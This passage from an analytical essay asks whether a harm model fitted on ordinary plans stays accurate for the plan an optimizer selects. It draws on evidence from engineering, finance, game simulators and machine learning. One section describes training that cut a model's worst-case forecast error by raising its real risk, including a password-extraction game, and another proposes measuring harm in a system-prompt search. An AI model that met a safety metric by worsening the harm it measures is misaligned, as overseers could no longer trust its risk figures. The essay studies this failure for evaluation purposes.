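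Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) measured how bad this can get in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. In one task, they had records of about 25,000 designs for a four-legged robot, the best of which scored 0.565. Plain optimization against a trained network produced designs that scored 0.293, worse than the best design they already had.

Earlier methods trained a second network to recognise realistic designs and kept the search among them. Trabucco and colleagues instead made the predicting network pessimistic in the places the search was likely to go. During training, they repeatedly started from recorded designs x and took 50 steps in whatever direction raised the prediction f(x). Then they adjusted the network to minimize

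½ × average of (f(x) − y)² + α × (average f at the designs reached − average f at the recorded designs)

where y is the recorded score. The first part fits the data. The second part lowers the predictions at the designs the search reached and raises them at the recorded ones. The weight α, which has nothing to do with the harm limit here, sets how pessimistic the network becomes. The final search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps, so that it stays where the training has lowered the predictions.

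On seven tasks, from DNA sequences to superconductors, this method averaged a normalized score of 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain optimization and 0.852 for the best alternative. Plain optimization did just as well on some tasks, including two of the three that involved proteins or DNA. Trabucco and colleagues also proved that, if α is large enough and the true score changes smoothly, the network doesn't on average overestimate the designs that the optimization reaches, though it can still overestimate an individual design.

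For these scores, each method proposed 128 designs, and the researchers reported the true score of the best one. That is fair when a laboratory can make 128 proteins and keep the brightest. The reactor's owners can't choose a schedule this way, because nobody can measure the harm probabilities of 128 schedules.

Staying near tested plans also limits only one of the planner's two extrapolations, the one from tested schedules to untested ones. The planner still has to extrapolate from 17 bar to 20 bar within each schedule. In the thousand-schedule example, the owners had tested every candidate, so a rule that allowed only tested schedules would have excluded none of them, and the search would still have returned a jam-prone schedule.

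### A million years of testing

The practice of refusing to accept very small failure probabilities as grounds for approval is oldest in aviation software. A common requirement is that a flight-control computer may fail with probability at most one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, calculated how much testing it would take to show this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A computer that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one computer and 114 years when testing ten thousand.

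Butler and Finelli then considered whether extrapolation could shorten the wait. The failure rate falls each time programmers find and fix a bug. For one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates can be extended to any target, much as the owners extend their fitted tail. At ten inputs per second, the target for the flight computer is about 3 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs, which the line reaches after 23 fixes. But the same line implies that finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years. For the five other programs in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the line holds all the way down to the target, so Butler and Finelli's objection stands even if the extrapolation is perfect.

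Redundancy doesn't make the number trustworthy either. If two teams write separate programs that each fail once in 100,000 runs, both programs fail together once in ten billion runs, provided the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Someone who begins with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure, should give it this probability of surviving a further time t:

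t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of lasting as long again is therefore one half. For the reactor, ten thousand clean runs give an even chance of ten thousand more, but only a 1% chance of a further million. An observer can be much more confident than this only by starting with a strong prior belief, and the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good track record could justify such a belief. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success, which is good but far below the reliability required in aviation.

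Both papers are about computers, and one of their reasons applies only partly to the reactor. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails when particular events combine, not when some identifiable stress gets too high. Such a system has no severity score, so there are no milder outcomes to extrapolate from. The reactor's owners do have a stress to measure, because ordinary bursts occur when the usual variation in pressure reaches an extreme. The jamming valve is more like software, because it works normally until certain conditions combine.

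There are exceptions even for software. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could be tested to the aviation standard in about 16 days, though they regard such systems as outside their subject. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every such case.

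Where it isn't possible, some engineers would drop the number. Ladkin (2005) writes of claims of ultra-low dangerous-failure rates that can't be demonstrated, "Best simply to give them up." Some official standards take a similar position. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because no available method gave results that deserved confidence.

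### Risk figures that change behaviour

In finance, the objection is that a risk figure can stop being accurate once people act on it. Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, states this as a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose." Risk models are built as if the market, like the weather, did not react to forecasts. But when many banks use similar models with similar limits, a rise in volatility pushes them all over their limits at once. They sell, prices fall further and buyers disappear. Danielsson describes this happening in 1998, after Russia's financial crisis.

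This differs from a search exploiting a fitted tail. In the thousand-schedule example, the valve jams at the same rate whatever the owners believe, and the search only finds the schedules where it can jam. In Danielsson's case, using the model changes the risk itself, so even a perfect model of last year's market would not have helped. The closer parallel in AI is an attacker who adapts to a model after its release. Jones and colleagues left such adaptation out of their forecasts.

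Danielsson also shows how a bank can deliberately lower its reported Value-at-Risk. The rules use a single point, the loss that the bank exceeds one time in a hundred. With a suitable pair of options, the bank can reduce the loss at that point, but its expected profit falls and its rarer losses beyond that point grow larger.

Danielsson and Zhou (2017) found in *Why risk is so hard to measure* that a bank can understate its risk without breaking any rule, partly because honest estimates are so uncertain. They resampled the returns of US stocks from 1926 to 2014. With 300 days of data, the 99% confidence interval for the one-in-a-hundred loss ran from 0.65 to 1.49 times the estimate. Even with 5,000 days, about 20 years, it ran from 0.84 to 1.20.

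A bank that wants to report a low figure can use this uncertainty as cover. By Danielsson and Zhou's formula for the sampling error, the lowest figure that a test at the 95% level would not reject is

true value × (1 − 1.96 × γ/√k)

where γ is the shape parameter and k is the number of losses beyond the reported level. (Their formula uses 1/γ, which they call the tail index.) With 1,000 days of data, k is 10. A portfolio with a shape of 0.2 could then report 12% too little, and one with a shape of 0.4 could report 25% too little. Heavier tails leave more room to understate, which fits their conclusion that the rules give banks an incentive to take on as much tail risk as possible.

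A limit can also fail when nobody misjudges or misreports anything. Armstrong and Brigo, in *Risk Managing Tail-Risk Seekers* (2019), study traders who gain from profits but hardly care whether a large loss becomes a huge one, for instance because the worst they face is losing their job. They prove that in many standard market models, such a trader is not restrained at all by a limit on Value-at-Risk or on expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the Value-at-Risk level. In these models, insurance against the rarest disasters sells for far more than its expected payout, so the trader can sell enough of it to finance any bet while keeping the expected loss within the limit. Better estimates can't fix this, because the model is already right. A limit that weights losses more heavily as they grow does restrain the trader.

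Similarly, the reactor's harm limit caps the probability of a burst, whatever its size, so it allows both a schedule with a one-in-a-million chance of cracking the vessel and one with the same chance of destroying the building.

### Deciding without a number

The earlier argument for extrapolating is also an objection to refusing the number. The owners must still run some schedule or close the plant, and if they run a schedule without stating a harm probability, they rely on an assumption that nobody can check.

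Littlewood and Strigini make this reply themselves, although people often cite them for the opposite view. They start from the premise that software should have numerical reliability targets wherever other risks have them. The target for aircraft systems, one catastrophic failure per billion hours, means roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. This is a sensible goal, even if no test can show that a given system meets it.

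Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the dispute after nearly twenty years. Some engineers they respected thought that asking for such probabilities wasted resources and encouraged self-deception. Others used the impossibility of proof to defend the existing system, in which regulators set a very low failure probability and then approve aircraft on the basis of good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini answered that choosing between these positions means asking which practices make accidents less frequent, which is a question about probabilities. They count it as a benefit of the calculation if it shows little ground for confidence in a system. The authorities can then refuse the system, accept it with limited confidence, or openly set a less strict target, at least for its early years. They regard setting a less strict target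 as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by stretching the evidence.

This seems the stronger position, but it does not address the refusers' worry about how a number will be used once it exists. When a figure of one in a million enters a planner through the constraint p(x) ≤ α, its caveats are lost. The search then allows a schedule at 0.99 in a million and forbids one at 1.01 in a million, although the fitted tail is not precise enough to distinguish either from ten in a million.

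### Using the number to rank designs

As a middle course, the owners can use the number to compare designs but not to approve one. Danielsson takes roughly this view of banks' risk models. They are useful inside a bank, where skilled staff can fit them to particular positions, and they work reasonably well in calm periods, but they are a poor basis for regulation.

A comparison of two designs can be right even when both harm probabilities are wrong, as long as they are wrong by the same factor. Suppose the owners consider adding a second cooling pump, and they estimate from the fitted tail that it would cut the harm probability from 10 in a million to 1 in a million. If the curve understates both figures by a factor of 20, the true probabilities are 200 and 20 in a million, and the pump still cuts the risk tenfold.

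The cancellation fails if the designs differ in something the tests can't reveal. All thousand schedules in the example had the same fitted harm probability, so ranking by it would have put the jam-prone schedules level with the safe ones. Ranking is therefore most reliable for a few designs that differ in known ways, and least reliable for the output of a wide search. Designs in conventional engineering often differ in known ways. Littlewood and Strigini describe how each new generation of a machine changes a few weak parts of a trusted design, so testing the new parts is enough to show that the whole has improved. They find this harder for software, because engineers have no agreed measure of how similar two programs are.

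The owners then need another way to justify running the schedule, and they could change the plant so that they no longer need such a small number. Suppose the harm they care about is an injury, and they build a wall around the vessel. If the wall fails to protect people in at most one burst in a thousand, a schedule that bursts the vessel once in a thousand runs would injure someone at most once in a million runs. Three thousand clean runs of the selected schedule would support that burst rate with 95% confidence, which is well within the owners' budget. They would need separate evidence for the wall, such as a calculation of the most energy that any burst could release. That calculation would have to cover the most violent burst any permitted schedule can cause, since the search might pick that schedule.

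## Does a model tested on ordinary plans stay right for the selected plan?

If the fitted tail were as accurate for the selected schedule as for the schedules the owners tested it on, they would need neither a wall nor a separate check. The case for extrapolating depends on this accuracy carrying over. A worst-case bound requires only that its one stated assumption also hold for the selected schedule. A post-selection check works whether or not the accuracy carries over, and limiting the search is meant to keep the selected schedule ordinary enough for the earlier test results to apply. The example of the thousand schedules and the jamming valves shows only that the accuracy can fail to carry over. Evidence on whether it fails in practice comes from finance, game playing, machine learning and structural design, and most of it concerns probabilities far from one in a million.

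### Bond portfolios at their limit

In *The Hidden Risks of Optimizing Bond Portfolios Under VaR*, Winker and Maringer (2005) tested the same risk models on random and optimized portfolios. Their investor had a million Swiss francs and a list of 10 or 20 bonds to choose from, and wanted the highest expected yield subject to a limit on the chance of losing more than 1% in a day. They drew 250 lists of each length from bonds traded on the Swiss exchange between 1999 and 2003. For each list, the investor chose a portfolio using 200 days of past prices, and they then checked how it behaved over the next 100 days.

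The *empirical* model counts the past days on which a portfolio would have lost too much. With 200 days and a 5% limit, a portfolio can have ten such days. The *normal* model fits a normal curve to the past results, using their average and standard deviation. Statistical tests rejected that curve for nearly every portfolio, so the empirical model looked like the better choice. The table gives the share of days on which the loss exceeded each model's estimate of the level passed 5% of the time.

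| Portfolios | Empirical, 10 bonds | Normal, 10 bonds | Empirical, 20 bonds | Normal, 20 bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, first day | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Optimized, first day | 7.6% | 3.6% | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| Optimized, 100 days | 10.6% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 9.6% |

On random portfolios, both models came close to 5%. At a 10% limit, the empirical model was clearly better, with 9.1% against 6.4% for ten bonds. The empirical model was clearly worse on optimized portfolios. The 7.6% in the table is only 19 of 250 portfolios and could be chance, but the 10.6% and both of the empirical model's figures for optimized portfolios of 20 bonds are too high to be chance. Some of the rise between the first day and the full 100 days probably isn't due to selection, since the normal model's figures rose as well. Winker and Maringer don't report the 100-day figures for random portfolios that would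 show how much.

They give two reasons for the reversal. The first is that the empirical model counts bad days but ignores how bad they were. Suppose one portfolio lost 5% on each of three past days, and another lost 1.1% on each of three. Each uses three of the ten permitted bad days, so the optimizer picks whichever pays more, and bonds with a history of massive losses usually pay more. The standard deviation reflects the difference, because three losses of 5% add about 20 times as much to the variance as three of 1.1%.

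The second reason is that the optimizer can shift the weights slightly, until a past loss of 1.01% becomes one of 0.99% and stops counting. This hardly changes the yield or the real risk. It also hardly changes the standard deviation, so the optimizer gains nothing from it under the normal model. The empirical model followed the data more closely, which gave the optimizer more details to exploit.

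A crude model still does not prevent breaches of stricter limits. When the limit was 2.5%, portfolios optimized under the normal model exceeded it on 6.2% of the 100 days with 10 bonds and on 8.0% with 20. Winker and Maringer add that the normal model understates risk at very small limits, but they had too few data to test limits below 2.5%.

These levels don't require extrapolation, because even a 2.5% limit leaves five past days beyond it. The study therefore measures how selection affects a model that needs no fitted tail. It also can't separate sampling noise from structured error. With only 200 days, noise may account for much of the excess, in which case a longer record would have reduced it.

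### Game models that passed their test

In the bond study, the investor used the same 200 days of data to choose a portfolio and to estimate its risk. Fresh random data would have exposed many of the bad choices. In the game simulators that Aguilar Martín studied, fresh random data don't help much, because the planner steers the game into states that random play seldom reaches.

The main experiment uses a chess variant on a 5-by-5 board. If a game reaches its 100th turn, the player with more pieces left wins. This tiebreak, described earlier, seldom decides random games but often decides competent ones. Aguilar Martín hand-wrote a simulator that lacks the rule and scores such games as draws, but otherwise matches the true game. It was right about more than 98% of the states that the planner visited. Across 2,400 games against an opponent with the full rules, the planner using this simulator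 scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the full rules. The 95% interval for the difference is 6.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

The language model GPT-5.4-mini then wrote its own simulators from the incomplete rules, in 20 attempts. Nine passed the acceptance test, which required a perfect match on about 40 random games. The tiebreak decided none of the games used to test those nine. Planners using them fell 15.4 points short of an even contest. When the model wrote simulators from the complete rules, all 20 passed, and planners using them fell 2.4 points short.

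The 98% figure comes from the planner's own states, so an average can hide important errors even when accuracy is measured in the right place. Fewer than one state in a hundred was wrong, but those states decided games. A test that requires every move to match finds the problem when it uses games between competent players. In one such test, accuracy fell from 100% to 99.96%, and the simulator failed.

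After the error was found, the language model could not correct it from examples alone. Aguilar Martín supplied 54 real examples of the tiebreak and allowed 12 rounds of revision, but neither of two model sizes worked out the rule, and accuracy stayed at about 96%. Once the written description included the rule, the model got it right on the first attempt. An engineer who concludes from a failed test that valves can jam is making an inference that this pipeline could not make from examples.

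The clearest success for testing a simulator on the situations a planner reaches comes from Beacon, a game Aguilar Martín built for this test. The players see only part of the situation, and the simulator has to infer the rest. A deliberately faulty simulator made no errors in 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, but play that relied on it then lost every game. When a trusted planner played one of the 2,000 games, the test found 4 errors in 8,190 checks and rejected the simulator. A pass mark of 99.9% would still have accepted it.

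One game of Beacon was enough to reveal the simulator's error because the trusted planner always reaches the part of the game where the simulator is wrong. For the reactor, running the selected schedule tests the model on the relevant plan, but jams are still rare under that schedule, so one run is not enough.

One null result supports ordinary testing. Aguilar Martín first tried three games with complete rules, including a 6-by-6 version of tic-tac-toe and the chess variant without the tiebreak. Of 30 simulators, 23 passed a test on random games. None of those 23 was noticeably less accurate on the states that a planner visits. The largest gap was 0.8 percentage points. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect a planner.

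Making the test fail took some effort. In Connect Four, every added rule that strongly affected competent play also decided at least 12% of random games, and a sample of 40 random games would miss such a rule less than 1% of the time. The chess variant was different because competent players reached the 100th turn in 43% of games and random players in 3%. So an ordinary test seems to be a good guide when much the same situations arise in planning and testing. For the reactor, that would mean the selected schedule's temperatures and feed rates fall well inside the tested range.

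### A wall in front of the reward

A month later, Aguilar Martín's *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) moved from board games to physical motion. A cart on a track can collect a small reward far to the left or one about three times as large far to the right, but a wall blocks the path to the larger reward. Depending on the wall's position, between 0.24% and 32% of runs with random pushes hit it. At the lowest rate, a test of 40 random runs would have a 91% chance of never hitting the wall.

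The planner generates many sequences of pushes, uses the model to predict where each one leads, makes the first push of the best sequence, and then plans again. With an accurate model, it goes left. With a model that lacks the wall but is otherwise exact, it drives right and spends the rest of the run pressed against the wall. This happened in every run and at every wall position, and the planner lost almost all the reward it could have earned. In a second task, with two hidden patches that freeze whatever enters them, random movement did better than the planner in all 100 paired runs.

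Aguilar Martín also worked out that, where the random runs lie close together, the acceptance test is guaranteed to detect an error as large as the missing wall if the model's predictions change only gradually from place to place. But only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries to its model fell in that region, so passing the test gave no such guarantee for the other 98%.

One detail of the set-up supports limiting the search. If the planner draws each push independently of the previous one, the imagined cart jitters back and forth and never gets near the distant reward. The two models then rank every sequence the same way. The model without the wall is as wrong as before, but its error does no harm because the search is too weak to reach it.

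In both the cart and the chess variant, an experimenter placed a hidden failure mode where the planner would encounter it. These examples show how the mechanism works and how much it can worsen outcomes, but not how often real systems contain such a failure mode. Neither involves a fitted tail. The simulators give definite predictions, and a planner that acts on a wrong prediction experiences the consequence often or always, rather than once in 30,000 runs.

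### Making a forecast accurate by raising the risk

Schwarzer and Niekum did extrapolate a tail in the experiments that trained a model to reduce the error of its own worst-case forecast. Training is also a search through possible settings of the model for one that scores well, and here the score was how closely the fitted line matched the worst outcomes in a larger set. Two early versions went wrong.

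In the first, training often made the forecast accurate by making the model's behaviour worse. The straight line through the ten highest scores usually overshoots, and training can close the gap by raising the real risk to meet the forecast. Training also made behaviour worse in an illustration with a simplified password game. Before training, the line underestimated the worst prompt's chance of extracting the password, putting it at about 35% when it was really 93%. After training, the forecast was 97.8% and the true chance was 98.3%, so the forecast error had almost vanished but the password was less safe.

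Schwarzer and Niekum fixed this with the rule mentioned earlier, discarding every part of an update that would raise a task's risk. This is simple for tasks in the larger set, because a task affects training only while the line underestimates it. For the ten scores that determine the line, they calculate how a small change in each would tilt the line and alter the total error. They keep a score's contribution only if lowering that score also lowers the error.

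The second failure appeared when training always used the same prompts to fit the line and the same others to check it. Training then raised the scores of only the prompts used for fitting, which lifted the line to the right height on the training examples without changing the shape of the tail. On held-out examples, the error was orders of magnitude larger. Shuffling the prompts before every step fixed the problem, because no prompt stayed in one role long enough for training to exploit this.

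A held-out test detects the second failure but not the first, because in the first case the forecast is accurate on new examples too. Detecting the first failure requires measuring the harm separately. For example, if the reactor's owners paid their engineers for accurate pressure forecasts, they would also have to monitor the pressures.

This is direct evidence that optimization can make a fitted tail unreliable, but it comes from small models, and the write-up describes the failures without saying how often they occurred. Training also changed the system that produced the tail, whereas the owners' search chooses among schedules whose tails do not change.

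### A target of one in ten million

The closest parallel to the reactor's harm limit is a problem from structural engineering. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) considers a hollow cylinder under tension. The designer wants the thinnest wall that keeps the chance of breaking below a target, but knows the material's strength only from a limited number of specimens. In the simulation, strength is normally distributed with a mean of 600 megapascals and a standard deviation of 60, so the true failure rate of any design can be calculated.

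US rules for commercial aircraft require a *basis value*, a strength that a stated share of the material, 99% in this example, exceeds with a stated confidence. The designer treats the basis value as the material's strength and multiplies the expected load by 1.5 for safety. Del Rosario and colleagues found that when the target was one failure in ten million, designs based on this value failed orders of magnitude more often than intended.

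In the example, with plentiful specimens, the basis value is about 460 megapascals, and the resulting cylinder fails about 7 times in a million, nearly 70 times the target of one in ten million. The calculation doesn't use the target, so the designer would build the same cylinder for a target of one in a hundred, and its failure rate would then be about 1,400 times lower than necessary. Basis values do provide a safety margin, but its size doesn't depend on the failure rate the designer wants. In a second example, a beam with a failure probability limit of 0.135%, basis values led to designs that were heavier than necessary.

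Designers can instead fit a normal curve to the specimens and extend it to the target, as the reactor's owners do with their tail. This *plug-in* method approaches the right answer as specimens accumulate, but del Rosario and colleagues judged that it produced too many under-built cylinders at realistic sample sizes. Suppose 100 specimens give a standard deviation 7% too low, a typical error. By the example's formulas, the cylinder then fails about 5 times in ten million, five times the target.

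To allow for this uncertainty, they propose requiring the estimated reliability to exceed the target by a margin that depends on the number of specimens. At one in ten million, the method gave no results for fewer than 50 specimens, because the required reliability came out above 100% in some simulated samples. They see this as partly an advantage, since the designer learns that the data can't support the target.

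This study does extrapolate far beyond its sample. But the plug-in designer fits a normal curve to data that are normal, so the study leaves out the error that worries the reactor's owners most. The candidate cylinders all share one set of specimens and differ only in thickness. If the designer overrates the material, every candidate looks too strong, and none is especially overrated for the search to pick out. For the owners, the study mainly shows that a safety factor chosen without reference to the harm limit can miss that limit by a wide margin in either direction.

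### Mortgages after the lenders changed

The largest failure outside a laboratory involved mortgage defaults, which are not rare. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a default model to American subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of these loans to investors than they later did. The model used information that lenders reported, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. It predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. For loans made in 2006, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low.

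A test under the old conditions would not have revealed the problem. Rajan and colleagues fitted the model to early loans with little documentation and tested it on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, and the average error was close to zero.

They argue that lenders had stopped looking at what the model left out. A bank that keeps a loan has reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure or an appraiser has inflated the price of the house. Investors who buy loans price them on the reported figures alone, so a bank that sells its loans gains nothing by checking. Borrowers with the same reported figures were therefore worse risks than before. In 1997, credit score and loan size explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates, and by 2006 they explained almost half. The journal version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), says lenders had an incentive to make loans that rate well on reported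 characteristics even if unreported ones point to a worse borrower. In this case thousands of loan officers, rather than a program, were selecting for a flawed measure.

House prices also fell, but about half of the error remained after Rajan and colleagues accounted for prices and kept refitting the model to newer loans. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that incentives fully explain such failures. They studied mortgages made between 2004 and 2016 and found that default models also went wrong for loans made after 2008, when the private market for packaged loans had almost disappeared. They think the link between a borrower's details and later incomes and house prices keeps changing. Fitting to a mix of good and bad years made the traditional statistical model more stable but did little for a machine learning method.

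The two explanations require different precautions. If the economy changed, the model would have failed for borrowers picked at random too, and a post-selection check in 2004 could not have revealed the problem in advance. If lenders responded to the model, the failure is of the same kind as the one involving Danielsson's banks. The equivalent at the plant would be operators who stop inspecting valves because only the pressure readings count towards approval.

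### The experiment that is missing

Only two of these bodies of evidence involve extrapolating a tail beyond the data. The others are analogues that involve selection but not extrapolation.

| Evidence | How rare the outcome was | Tail extended beyond the data? | What did the selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond portfolios | 1 day in 10 to 1 in 40 | no | a search for yield within a risk limit |
| Chess variant | 1 random game in 40 | no | a planner using the simulator |
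| Cart and wall | 1 random run in 3 to 1 in 400 | no | a planner using the simulator |
| Forecast training | the worst of 891 prompts or 1,920 grid layouts | yes | training for a small forecast error |
| Cylinder | 1 in 10 million | yes, with the right kind of curve | a search for the thinnest wall |
| Mortgages | 1 loan in 7 | no | lenders choosing borrowers |

None of them takes many plans with different tails, extrapolates each one, has a search pick the best plan within a harm limit, and then measures the harm that plan actually causes. Jones and colleagues follow this order when they choose between two attackers, but they have only two options and no harm limit.

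The full experiment is feasible in a simulated reactor where the pressure at each moment depends only on the pressure just before, the schedule and a random disturbance. In such a reactor, a program can calculate each schedule's exact chance of a burst, however small, by working backwards from the end of the batch. The experimenter would generate a thousand schedules, give the planner ten thousand test runs of each, fit the tails, and let the planner choose. The experimenter would then report the true harm probability of the selected schedule divided by the average for all schedules that passed. In the thousand-schedule example, this ratio is about 25.

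Repeating the experiment with more candidates and more test runs would show which kind of error is present. If the ratio stays near 1 as the number of candidates grows, the model's accuracy on ordinary schedules carries over to the selected one, and the case for extrapolating is much stronger. If the ratio grows with the number of candidates but shrinks steadily with more test runs, that suggests sampling noise. A wrong curve shape would keep the ratio high however many runs the planner had, as long as the cut-off stayed the same. A hidden failure mode would keep the ratio high until there were enough test runs to include it, and then the ratio would drop quickly. The experimenter should also report the average harm, because a curve that is equally wrong for every schedule gives a ratio of 1 even though the harm exceeds the limit.

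The same simulation could compare the four responses fairly by giving each the same total number of runs and recording how much product it yields and how often it exceeds the harm limit. Any runs used for a post-selection check would count toward that total. Both measures are needed because a planner that refuses every schedule would never exceed the limit but would yield no product.

A simulation's result depends heavily on how often its designer makes danger go with reward, so a second version should use failures that nobody planted. A developer could search a thousand system prompts for the one that makes a small language model most helpful, while requiring that at most one query in 100,000 has a better than even chance of producing a forbidden sentence. If the developer fitted each prompt's tail to 1,000 queries, the extrapolation would be a hundredfold, the same factor as going from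 the owners' ten thousand runs to a million.

The developer can feasibly measure the true harm probability at that level, because they can compute the chance of one exact sentence without sampling answers. For a prompt exactly at the limit, three million fresh queries would contain about 30 dangerous ones, enough to measure its harm probability to within about 18%. The developer would do this for the selected prompt and for a few dozen others drawn at random from those that passed. They would then repeat the search on different subsets of the thousand, because one unlucky prompt could decide the result of a single search.
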